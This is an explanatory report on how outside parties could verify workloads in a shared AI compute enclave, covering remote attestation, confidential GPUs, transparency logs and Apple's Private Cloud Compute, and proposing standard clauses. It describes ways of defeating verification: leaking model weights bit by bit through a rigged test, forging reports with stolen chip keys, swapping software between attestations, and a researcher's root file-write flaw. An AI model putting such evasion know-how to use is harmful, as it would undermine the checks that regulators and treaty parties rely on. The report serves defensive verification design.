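# Standards for a shared AI compute enclave: how outside parties could verify which workloads it runs

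## What a shared compute enclave is and what outsiders must be able to check

A shared compute enclave is a guarded cluster of AI chips that several parties use under agreed rules although they do not trust one another. The parties could be two rival governments, or an AI company and the agency that regulates it. Each wants to run computations on data that the others must not see, and to have proof that the machines ran only the agreed workloads. A workload is one job on the cluster, consisting of its program, model, data, settings and permitted outputs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls such a facility a neutral mutually verified data centre, which the parties build, maintain and secure together without any of them getting access to the data inside.

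As of late 2026, there is no public sign of a shared compute enclave in operation, or of an adopted standard for one. Working trials are far smaller. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ran secret test questions against a secret Google model on a single AI chip. A standard for the full facility would have to specify which workloads may run, what evidence the operator must produce, and who checks that evidence.

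### Why distrustful parties would share a cluster

A state may refuse to limit its own advanced AI if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same, because restraint on one side alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, but adds that the mechanisms for such checks vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Companies face a commercial version of the problem, since a firm that pays for safety measures wants to know that its competitors pay too.

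The regulator's case is more mundane. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) observes that developers generally let outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, but withhold the training data, the algorithms and the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). An evaluator who wants to look deeper can ask for a copy of the weights, but the developer is afraid of losing them. The evaluator can instead send the tests to the developer's machines, but the developer can then read them, and Trask and colleagues point out that they may end up in a later model's training data. A cluster that neither side controls alone would remove the need to choose between these options.

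Inspectors visiting an ordinary data centre can learn almost nothing about what its computers are running without special tools, according to a blog post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The same racks can also run a safety test in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Still, the chips are the best place to start. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives three reasons: advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power, big clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and chips can't be copied the way files can, so governments can restrict who has them.

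### A facility and a chip feature with the same name

Engineers already use the word "enclave" for a much smaller thing, a protected area inside a processor that keeps code and data from the machine's owner and can produce a signed account of what it runs. Trask and colleagues mean this processor feature when they write of a secure enclave, in their case on a machine with one Nvidia H100, an AI chip. The feature is also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a name that avoids confusion with a shared compute enclave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) defines a TEE by what it shuts out: the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several users) and even the owner of the hardware.

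A shared enclave would probably contain many TEEs. But a TEE's signed account covers only the code in that processor, not the other racks, the cables leaving the building or physical tampering by a technician. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes combining the chips' signed accounts with tamper-evident cameras and access controls across a whole data centre, and opening that evidence to third parties. Aarne adds that much of the technology exists in pieces but nobody has standardised it, and that without precise standards governments can neither mandate it nor make agreements about it.

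### The parties, in a hypothetical case

In this hypothetical example, states A and B are rivals in AI and have set up a shared enclave in a neutral host state. It has 1,024 accelerators (chips specialised for AI computation) in 128 servers of eight. State A has a secret model, which state B fears could help terrorists make biological weapons. The two have agreed on a safety test, including how to put the questions, how to score the answers and what score counts as a pass. State B wrote the questions and keeps them secret. The job loads A's model and B's questions, runs the test, releases only the word "pass" or "fail" to both states, and erases everything else. Real US and Chinese officials planned to discuss a related subject, ways of sharing tests for advanced AI, in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

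States A and B are the *tenants*, who bring the workloads and own the secrets. The *operator*, say a joint company, runs the machines and must show that only agreed workloads ran. Many papers call this party the prover and assume that it also owns the secrets. In a shared enclave the tenants own them, so the operator has to prove things about jobs whose contents it is not allowed to read. Trask and colleagues gave the corresponding party in their scheme only the ability to switch the machine off, which is a sensible limit on the operator's privileges here too. The *verifier* is the outside body that checks the operator's claims. Baker and colleagues allow it to be a government agency or a third party; in the illustration it is an inspectorate that answers to both A and B.

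The *host state* owns none of the secrets but controls the ground, the power supply and the police. Harack and colleagues warn that physical access to the hardware might let a state extract data from a TEE or insert code, so political neutrality alone does not make a host safe. The *chip supplier* matters too, because a TEE protects its user only as long as the supplier and the machine's owner do not collude, according to Trask and colleagues. If the supplier is headquartered in state A, state B has little reason to assume they won't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) extends this concern to every firm in the supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, and says that mutual confidence in the hardware might take years of collaboration.

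One organisation can fill several of these roles. In the *Double Blind Evals* trial, Google DeepMind owned the model, Google's cloud supplied the machine, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, the hardware's signed statement of what it ran. AVERI, the nonprofit that evaluated the model's answers, accepted this setup even though some of Google's code was not open to inspection. State B would be unlikely to accept the same arrangement from state A, so a standard has to specify which roles one party may combine.

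### The cryptographic vocabulary

The evidence that passes between these parties consists largely of short numbers that stand for long files.

A *hash* function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a different one, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If $w$ is A's weight file, then $H(w)$ identifies the model without revealing it. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the verifier checks a server's open code. The server then computes the hash of the secret weights it has loaded, and a certificate links that hash to a test score, so an outsider learns that the model now running is the one that received the score.

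A digital *signature* shows who issued a message. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware signs the hash of the weights together with a nonce, a number for one-time use:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(H(w), \text{nonce})$$

If the verifier picks a new nonce for each request, the operator cannot pass off last month's signature as today's.

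A *measurement* is a hash of software or firmware, taken before it runs. In Trask and colleagues' scheme, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. The verifier holds the approved measurement, called the reference value. If an operator swaps in an operating system that secretly copies files, the measurement changes and no longer matches the reference value.

A matching measurement shows that the approved software is running, but that software can still be flawed. Trask and colleagues give the example of a machine that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the hash. The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. In their trial, its software included every layer from the firmware through the operating system to the application, and a flaw in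 any layer could defeat the guarantee. With 1,024 accelerators, the base may also include the network equipment between the servers.

A *commitment* is a hash that binds its sender to data that somebody may demand later. For example, State A gives the verifier $H(w)$, the hash of a file $w$, in January. In March, A loads a file into the enclave, where a program computes its hash. If the two hashes differ, A has loaded a different file. If an outsider could guess the data $x$, the sender adds a random string $r$ and hands over $H(r, x)$. Otherwise, if $x$ were either "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matches.

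### The four checks

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four checks on what organisations declare, under confidentiality protections, about their own chips and workloads.

1. The declared records are accurate. State A could announce its best model and load a weaker, harmless one.
2. The declared workloads obey the rules. An honest record can describe a forbidden job, such as training on prohibited biological data.
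3. Nothing undeclared ran on the known cluster. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fit in the memory of 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes apiece. If the test uses only those, the operator has 999 others to account for.
4. No unknown cluster exists. State A could keep a secret data centre and train whatever it likes there.

If all four claims are true, it follows that no large-scale use of AI chips has broken the rules. A cheat, however, will go for whichever check is easiest to evade, so Baker and colleagues approximate the chance of catching a violation by the lowest of the four detection probabilities:

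$$P(\text{detection}) \approx \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4)$$

To take invented figures, a regime with a 90 per cent chance of catching false records, forbidden jobs and undeclared use, but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, catches a clever cheat about 20 per cent of the time. (The approximation leaves out a cheat who spreads small violations over several checks.)

A standard for a shared enclave can address false records, forbidden jobs and undeclared use inside the enclave, but not hidden clusters elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise acknowledges that if verification devices were fitted to chosen data centres, evidence from those sites would not cover activity at others. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verifying AI computation, a reply to a reader calls secret data centres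 a very important problem, but out of scope and more political than technical. Finding hidden clusters falls to intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspectors who track chips.

How much this matters depends on the claim being verified. If A and B want assurance that neither trains a forbidden model anywhere, even a perfect enclave leaves the 20 per cent unchanged. If B only wants to know whether one particular model passed one test, the secret data centre doesn't matter, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier of narrower claims can skip or simplify some of the checks. Even then, the result applies only to the file with the tested hash, and doesn't show whether A runs that file in its own data centres. To check that, Harack and colleagues would have those centres produce commitments for comparison in the neutral one.

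Checking workloads inside the enclave is also difficult. A check on whether a job obeys the rules can be no better than the rules and the tests, and Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for catching undeclared use, does not address that check. Small jobs are another difficulty. Baker and colleagues' framework covers workloads that use thousands of chips for months, and they warn that random sampling may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. The test in the illustration might use 25 chips for an afternoon. A standard for the enclave would have to account for every job, which is stricter than their framework requires but probably easier to do in a single purpose-built hall than across a country's data centres.

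### Cheating and theft

The verifier fears cheating, while the operator and the tenants fear theft of weights, code and data. The obvious remedy for either fear makes the other worse, a problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The problem is older than AI. Saddam Hussein, for example, kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he worried that they might expose his security apparatus to foreign powers.

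Testers also have information to protect. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, as Harack notes, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. Test questions can also leak into training by accident. In a 2024 study cited by Trask and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined.

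Baker and colleagues describe clusters that would ease the conflict by letting a lot of information in and very little out. The one-trillion-parameter model contains 16 trillion bits, while a "pass" or "fail" answer contains one. A single answer therefore reveals almost nothing about A's model, but B supplies the test, and a dishonest test could return "pass" whenever one chosen weight is positive. Run many times, on a different weight each time, it would copy out part of the model bit by bit. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program both sides approve could let a test run the model but bar it from reading individual weights at will. Capping the number of runs would also help. With such limits, B can't tell from a bare "fail" whether the model is dangerous or the test broke.

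Today's chips probably could not enforce these limits against a determined state. Harack thinks confidential computing, the industry's name for running workloads inside TEEs, is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets from an attacker such as the United States or China, because its designers did not have such attackers in mind. A company and its regulator could therefore start with chip features already on the market, but States A and B would also need jointly inspected hardware and continuous monitoring of the building around it.

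## Remote attestation on confidential GPUs

A company and its regulator could start with chip features that rely on remote attestation, in which a machine sends a signed report of its hardware and software to someone who cannot inspect it in person. In the illustration, state A would store its encrypted model in the shared enclave and keep the key at home, releasing the key only to a machine whose report it had checked.

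The names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The machine is the *Attester*, and its signed account is *Evidence*. A *Verifier* appraises the Evidence under an agreed policy and passes the result to a *Relying Party*, here state A, which decides whether to trust the machine. The Verifier also needs reference values and *Endorsements*, such as a certificate that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) names manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers of both.

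An RFC 9334 Verifier only appraises Evidence, whereas the inspectorate in the illustration has to check the whole facility. The inspectorate could run a Verifier as one of its tools.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose one server will run the safety test on A's model. A's key service sends the server a fresh nonce so that nobody can pass off an old signature as new.

The test will run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the hypervisor and the host's operating system cannot read it. Intel sells this feature as TDX, and AMD sells its version as SEV-SNP. As each layer of software loads, the machine hashes it and folds the hash into a register:

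$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c))$$

Here $c$ is the component about to run, and $\|$ joins two strings. Software can extend the register but cannot restore an earlier value, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel's registers cover the firmware settings, the operating system's kernel with its boot parameters, and the applications. A separate measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware.

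The virtual machine then requests a signed report of these values from the processor. Intel's report has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine fills in, with enough room for a hash of both the nonce and a public key made for this session. The GPU produces its own report. According to a developer's outline in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver requests signed measurements of the driver and the GPU's firmware from a small controller on the GPU.

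A signature is useful only if the Verifier knows whose key made it. Each chip leaves the factory with a secret key (Gloria Z, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026), which certifies the attestation key that signs reports. The Verifier follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate and checks with an online service whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for confidential AI, uses the GPU's certificate chain to confirm that Nvidia made the chip and that it is in confidential mode.

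Next, the Verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, which Intel calls "golden measurements". For GPUs, an Nvidia service provides these values. Nvidia lists separate error codes in its attestation software for a wrong nonce, a broken certificate chain and a mismatched firmware version.

If everything matches, A's key service encrypts the model key with the session's public key, so that only this virtual machine can open it. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds a step, in which the machine first receives a token confirming that it passed and then exchanges the token for the key. State B follows the same procedure for its test questions. The job needs both the model and the questions, so either state can block it by withholding its key.

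That veto does not cover jobs that need nothing from the other state. If A wants to train a forbidden model on its own data, it needs only its own key. The inspectorate therefore has to appraise every machine itself, whichever tenant is using it.

On commercial machines, the manufacturers fill most of the RFC 9334 roles. An enclave could take some of them over:

| Role | Commercial machines in 2026 | The enclave of states A and B |
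|---|---|---|
| Attester | Confidential virtual machine and its GPUs | The same |
| Endorser | Intel or AMD for the processor, Nvidia for the GPU | The same firms, because they hold the root keys |
| Reference Value Provider | Nvidia for GPU drivers and firmware, other builders for the rest | The inspectorate, after both states have examined the software |
| Verifier | Often a cloud service of Intel or Nvidia | The inspectorate, on its own machines |
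| Relying Party | The customer's key service | The key services of A and B |

### Joining a processor to a GPU

A TEE in the CPU is of little use for AI by itself, because the weights and prompts have to move to the GPU, a separate device. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, describes two ways to extend the protection to the GPU.

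One approach uses accelerators with their own trusted execution environment (TEE). The accelerator keeps decrypted data in private memory, turns off its debugging features and signs its own reports. In the stricter variant, only the accelerator can use the decryption key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. In the other variant, the CPU decrypts the data in its own TEE and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. Nvidia's confidential mode, introduced with the H100, needs a CPU that supports confidential computing, according to *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across a cluster. Compromising either chip could then expose A's weights.

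The other approach is for accelerators without such features. The hardware lets only the processor's TEE reach the accelerator, or the designers treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, partly because data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. The Verifier also gets no signed report from the accelerator itself. For parties as distrustful as A and B, a standard should require the first approach.

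Sources disagree about how Nvidia GPUs protect data in their memory. *C8s* describes confidential mode as encrypting the memory. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that access controls protect it and that the chip does not encrypt it byte by byte. Access controls keep other software out but might not stop a person with laboratory equipment, so the enclave's guards would need to know which description is right.

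### From one GPU to a cluster

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, protects multi-GPU jobs by giving one tenant all of a server's connected GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation can divide eight GPUs among tenants in sets of one, two, four or eight, and can encrypt the traffic between GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two tenants side by side on a server with eight Blackwell B300s, and each tenant saw only its own two GPUs.

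A program on the host divides up the GPUs and sets the switches' routing tables, which determine where traffic between GPUs can go. Neither the program nor the tables appear in the Evidence, so a tenant still has to trust the host's configuration. Reserving a whole server for each job would reduce the problem, because no other tenant's GPUs would share the switches.

Fitting a large model on one server has become easier as accelerator memory has grown. With 80-gigabyte accelerators, A's trillion-parameter model would occupy four servers of eight accelerators each. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, so a single eight-accelerator server could hold the model with about 300 gigabytes to spare.

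A larger job would span several servers and produce Evidence from many devices. The IETF calls such a system a composite device. In *C8s*, each server sends a combined report on its processor and GPUs to a central service, which checks all the measurements. With this design, a sweep of the illustrative enclave would yield 128 combined reports covering 1,024 accelerators, and it would also need reports from the network equipment. An IETF wiki page shows that Nvidia already publishes reference values for network cards and switches as well as GPUs.

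Nvidia describes its Rubin platform as the first TEE to cover a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every internal connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. But attesting all these parts as one system is still a challenge, according to the abstract of a talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing. The illustrative enclave would fill 15 such racks, so its standard would also have to cover the network between them.

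### Speed and monitoring

Confidential mode now reduces speed only modestly if engineers configure the software well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, using one server with eight B200s, another Blackwell chip. Well-configured inference (running a finished model) lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its throughput, and training lost 10 to 13 per cent. With poorly suited software settings, inference lost 30 to 40 per cent.

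Yin and Wang measured larger losses on the B300, of 13 to 27 per cent for several common inference workloads. In one test, changing one setting recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed. Their figures come from single runs, and both pairs of authors work for companies in the field, so independent measurements would be welcome.

Both papers found that the GPU itself calculates almost as fast as before. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, a standard operation, at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from encrypted communication between chips. Every message between processor and GPU takes a fixed amount of extra time, so software that sends many small messages incurs this delay most often. Asad and Grunseid also measured a separate slowdown from encrypted traffic between GPUs, and they attribute the entire loss of speed in training to it. Even a 27 per cent loss would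 hardly matter for a safety test that takes an afternoon. The slowdown for training across the whole enclave is less certain, because neither paper measured confidential traffic between servers.

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode disables the tools that record GPU activity, because those records could leak secrets. Gloria Z notes that a verifier could use the chip's performance counters to compare declared workloads with actual use, but that they can also expose private data. If the enclave runs in confidential mode, the inspectorate will probably have to look for undeclared work from outside the chips, for example by measuring electricity use and network traffic.

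### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves only that a genuine chip in confidential mode loaded known software and signed the report after the Verifier's request.

The attestation report doesn't show what the software does with its inputs. If the approved test program wrote B's secret questions to a log file that left the enclave, every measurement would still match. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists malicious workload images and applications that log their inputs among the things confidential computing does not protect against. It adds that business partners often don't need to read each other's source code, but that high-assurance deployments may call for source review or an outside audit. A and B would want both, and some companies already publish their server software for this purpose.

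Reviewing the code is not enough if the measurement leaves something out. Gloria Z points to startup options and environment variables, which can change a program's behaviour without changing its code. She cites an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits that identified incomplete measurements as a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's system for private AI. Attackers can also alter software after launch without changing the boot measurements.

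A report on one virtual machine also does not cover other virtual machines. The host could start another one that runs a different model without any monitoring. Gloria Z estimates that 1 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, could carry out $10^{24}$ operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. At the same speed per chip, the 999 accelerators that the illustrative safety test leaves idle would reach the limit in under 12 days.

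If every accelerator had to provide a report, the inspectorate could compare the reports with a list of the chips in the building and ask the operator to explain any missing ones. But each report describes one moment, and an operator who knew the schedule could switch software between reports. The inspectorate would therefore have to request them at unpredictable times.

### Tying a virtual machine to a site

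Ordinary attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues make this point about processors, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes it about Nvidia's GPUs. An operator could run A's model in a private workshop, where nobody would stop it from tampering with the hardware, and still return a valid report.

Rezabek and colleagues propose *Data Center Execution Assurance* to close this gap. Their design adds a second signature from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how a server started up. The data centre's owner issues a certificate for each TPM in the building, so a TPM's signature connects its server to the site.

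Collecting the two signatures separately would not be enough. A cheat could run the virtual machine in the workshop and forward all questions for the TPM to an honest server in the data centre. The design therefore links the signatures. In the version for a server whose software the owner does not control, it works as follows:

1. At startup, the processor records the firmware, the host's kernel and a program called the virtual TPM in the physical TPM.
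2. The physical TPM locks the virtual TPM's signing key to those measurements, so the key is available only if the server has started the expected software.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its own attestation report, which the processor's signature then covers.
4. The outside party sends a nonce, and checks that both reports answer it, that they refer to the same key and that their overlapping boot measurements agree.

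The virtual machine can make the final comparison itself and release only a yes-or-no result, which keeps details of the server private. A simpler version lets the cloud provider run the host software and the virtual TPM, but the link then depends on the provider operating them honestly. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers for recording measurements of software loaded after launch, so it cannot yet support the full design.

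The design assumes that the data centre's owner will not tamper with its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That assumption is reasonable for Google and a paying customer, but much less safe for an operator under pressure from a government that wants a rival's most advanced model. The TPM doesn't measure its own position, so the evidence of location is the owner's statement that a particular TPM is in a particular building. In the shared enclave, the inspectorate could install the TPMs, issue their certificates and cancel a server's certificate when the server leaves.

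### Dependence on custody and manufacturers

Researchers with physical access to a machine have defeated attestation on current processors, in some cases for less than $1,000. According to Rezabek and colleagues, Intel and AMD reply that they do not promise protection against such attacks. Nvidia also lists physical attacks among the risks that its design does not cover. This exclusion makes sense for a cloud company that secures its own data centers against outsiders, but in a shared enclave the operator and the host state might themselves carry out such attacks.

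Anyone who holds a chip's secret key can, in principle, sign a valid report for any software without having the chip, as Gloria Z explains, so the damage from an attack could spread beyond the machine attacked. Checking reports against a list of the enclave's chips would at least expose any signed with a key stolen from a chip elsewhere. If the key came from a chip inside the enclave, the remedy is to detect the tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaty verification should aim for tamper-evident hardware, because hardware that no state could break into is not a realistic standard.

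Manufacturers could also forge reports without breaking into anything. They issue the certificates, so they could certify a false key, whether by choice or under orders from their government. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all headquartered in the United States. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely on manufacturers from one country alone, and suggests requiring signatures from several parties. The inspectorate's TPM would add one signature, but a processor with a false key could still send it false measurements to sign. Other proposals avoid relying on any shared chip.

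Nvidia generates the reference values for its GPUs when it builds its drivers and firmware, and distributes them through its own service. If a measurement matches, state B learns that the GPU runs what Nvidia released, but not what that software does. Even after reading Nvidia's published attestation code, the developer who outlined the GPU's reports had to ask what the driver measurement covers. For some other software, outsiders have had no way to work out the right value. Rezabek and colleagues mention a layer in Microsoft's cloud, between the virtual machine and the hypervisor, whose code Microsoft formerly kept closed.

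Updates also cannot fix some flaws. Manufacturers can repair firmware, but not the first code that runs at power-on, which sits in read-only memory on the chip. Other flaws are leaks from circuits that make the processor fast, and Gloria Z notes that closing them can reduce performance. A standard must allow for a whole model of chip suddenly becoming unacceptable, which could remove most of the enclave's capacity.

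### Clauses for attestation

The *evidence format* should require a report from the processor and from every GPU, switch and network card that a job uses, along with their certificates. The inspectorate should be able to check all of it on its own Verifier, without a manufacturer's cloud service. The format should also carry a version number. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says its reference files for network devices follow a draft specification that may still change.

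To check that attestations are fresh, the inspectorate should send its own nonce before each job and at random times, to both idle and busy machines. The standard should set a deadline for the response and specify an inspection as the first consequence of missing it, since the cause might be only a broken cable.

States A and B should both sign the list of *reference values*, which must cover startup options as well as programs. Where no reference value exists, as with the program that divides up a server's GPUs, the standard should identify the gap and specify another safeguard, such as reserving the whole server for one job.

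Revocation has to apply to software as well as to chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone restarts a retired program with a known flaw and uses it to obtain the model's key, so every key service must stop accepting a program on the day it is withdrawn. The enclave also needs a rule for revocations by the manufacturer, because Nvidia runs the service that reports whether a GPU's certificate is still valid, and whoever controls that service could halt the enclave.

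A *minimum firmware* clause should specify the oldest acceptable version for each device and the number of days the operator has to install a security fix. Each fix changes the measurements, so A and B must approve new reference values within the same period or the updated machines will fail attestation. If a manufacturer cannot repair a flaw, either state should be able to demand that the chip be withdrawn from jobs involving that state's secrets.

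*Physical custody* starts before the first attestation. The inspectorate should record the identity of every chip on arrival, seal the servers and keep them under continuous watch. If a server goes unwatched, even for an hour's repair, the inspectorate should treat it as a new machine, examining it and issuing a new TPM certificate before it handles secrets again.

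## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and published server software

Outsiders can learn little from the hash in an attestation report unless they can look up the software it identifies. Apple has made that possible for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the server system it introduced in 2024 for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, tablets and computers. PCC handles requests that are too demanding for the user's own device.

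A server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple could not use the end-to-end encryption that protects its users' messages. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, might have helped, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) says it did not yet scale to large language models. Apple therefore has to convince people that its servers delete what they read. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that no cryptographic protocol can force a machine to do that. Deletion depends on the software, so outsiders need to see it.

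Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the design, sets five requirements:

- *Stateless computation*: the servers use personal data only to answer the request, and keep none of it afterwards.
- *Enforceable guarantees*: technical controls have to enforce the promises, without relying on outside components such as load balancers.
- *No privileged runtime access*: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
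- *Non-targetability*: an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without a broad attack on the whole system.
- *Verifiable transparency*: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the same software is running in production.

### From a phone to a logged server

Apple signs each software release and adds its measurements to a public transparency log. When a server starts, its security processor loads a list of permitted programs, which Apple has signed for that particular server. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running. (Apple calls this processor the Secure Enclave, using the word in its chip sense.)

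A user's phone then asks for available servers and receives a small selection. For each one, it checks the certificate and looks for the reported measurement in the log. If $m(B)$ is the measurement of the server's software and $\mathcal{L}$ is the log, the phone continues only if

$$m(B) \in \mathcal{L}$$

The user's device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed its checks can open it. The load balancers that route the request cannot read it. The server deletes the data after answering. At every restart, the security processor also discards the encryption keys for the data volume, which makes anything left there unreadable.

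Apple also left out tools that administrators normally use. The servers have no remote shell for logging in and typing commands, and no general-purpose logging. The only metrics and log entries that can leave a server are of types that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. A shared enclave could copy these restrictions almost unchanged. Its operator would have to restart or replace a faulty server and would lose some computing time, but the restrictions would remove the risk of an administrator changing the software after attestation.

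Non-targetability is harder to copy. Apple removes identifying details from requests, and an outside company relays them so that Apple does not see the user's internet address. An attacker who controls one server therefore cannot steer a particular person's requests to it. In the illustrative enclave, the inspectorate could assign jobs to servers at random. If one of the 128 servers were compromised, a job that needs one server would land on it with a probability of 1/128, or 0.8 per cent. Over 100 such jobs, the probability of at least one landing there is

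$$1 - \left(\frac{127}{128}\right)^{100} \approx 54\%$$

Apple's users send different data each time, so one compromised server receives only a small part of it. State A would load the same secret model for every job, so assigning even one job to a compromised server could expose the whole model.

### What a log can prove

Transparency logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. With four releases, whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the log's keeper computes and signs a single value, the root:

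$$r = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

To prove that the third release is in the log, the keeper supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)$. Anyone who knows $h_3$ can then recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. For a log with 1,000 releases, such a proof needs only about ten hashes. A similar proof, checked against the old and new roots, shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. A keeper who has deleted an entry cannot produce that proof.

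A dishonest log keeper could still maintain two logs, a clean one for researchers and another for a victim's phone. Each would pass these tests, and the fraud would be detected only if somebody compared their roots. Apple's research tools can check the log's consistency, and *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* notes that users can review the log records on their own devices. In a shared enclave, States A and B and the inspectorate could easily compare roots by exchanging them every day.

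The log makes it harder to replace a release silently, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes. But a log entry, like a matching measurement, doesn't show that the software is safe. Phones would accept a release with a data leak until someone found the flaw.

Apple promises to publish each image (the complete set of server software) within 90 days of adding it to the log, or when the related software updates become available, whichever comes first. A release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it. This delay might be tolerable in Apple's case, because the log entry remains as evidence and a scandal would hurt the company. Later detection would do little to help state A, whose model could be stolen within hours.

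### What researchers receive, and what they have found

Besides the images, researchers get a security guide and a Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC software on an ordinary Mac. They can modify and debug the software and send requests to demonstration models. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also announced the release of source code for some components, including the program that builds attestations and the one that filters outgoing logs. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

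Apple publishes source code only for selected components, under a licence that limits its use, so researchers have to work out the rest from machine code. The research environment runs in a virtual machine, which required Apple to adapt the startup process and the kernel. It closely matches a production server, but a fault in the real hardware might not show up in it.

Even so, it has produced at least one serious finding. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the startup process that let an attacker write files with full administrator rights and divert some of the server's operating records. The records included token counts, timings and request identifiers, but the published work did not show theft of prompt text, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026). The demonstration took place in the research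 environment, with no reported compromise of production servers. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. A later PCC release fixed the flaw, according to its public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026).

The altered research server and a clean one looked identical in the attestation fields the researcher could inspect, which is the most worrying detail for a shared enclave. Apple says its attestation includes all code on the server, and that may be true, because the planted file was a configuration file, not code. Configuration can determine where a server sends its records, so the enclave's measurements have to cover the startup options and every writable setting that survives a restart.

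### Hardware between the factory and the data centre

A phone's check of server software is reliable only if the server's hardware is genuine. At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues the certificate that phones check for only after these steps are complete.

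Apple also commissions outside audits of this process and publishes a new report every quarter, each covering the preceding twelve months. EY (2026) concluded that the controls were effective for the year to April 2026. Every server had to pass five checks, and issuing a certificate required staff from three separate Apple teams. The process also includes a check that the offline signing hardware has issued no other certificates.

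Requiring three teams protects against a corrupt employee, but not against a decision by Apple itself. As described, the process does not require the outside observer's agreement. In the shared enclave, states A and B and the inspectorate should each hold part of the signing authority, so a server cannot enter service if any of them objects.

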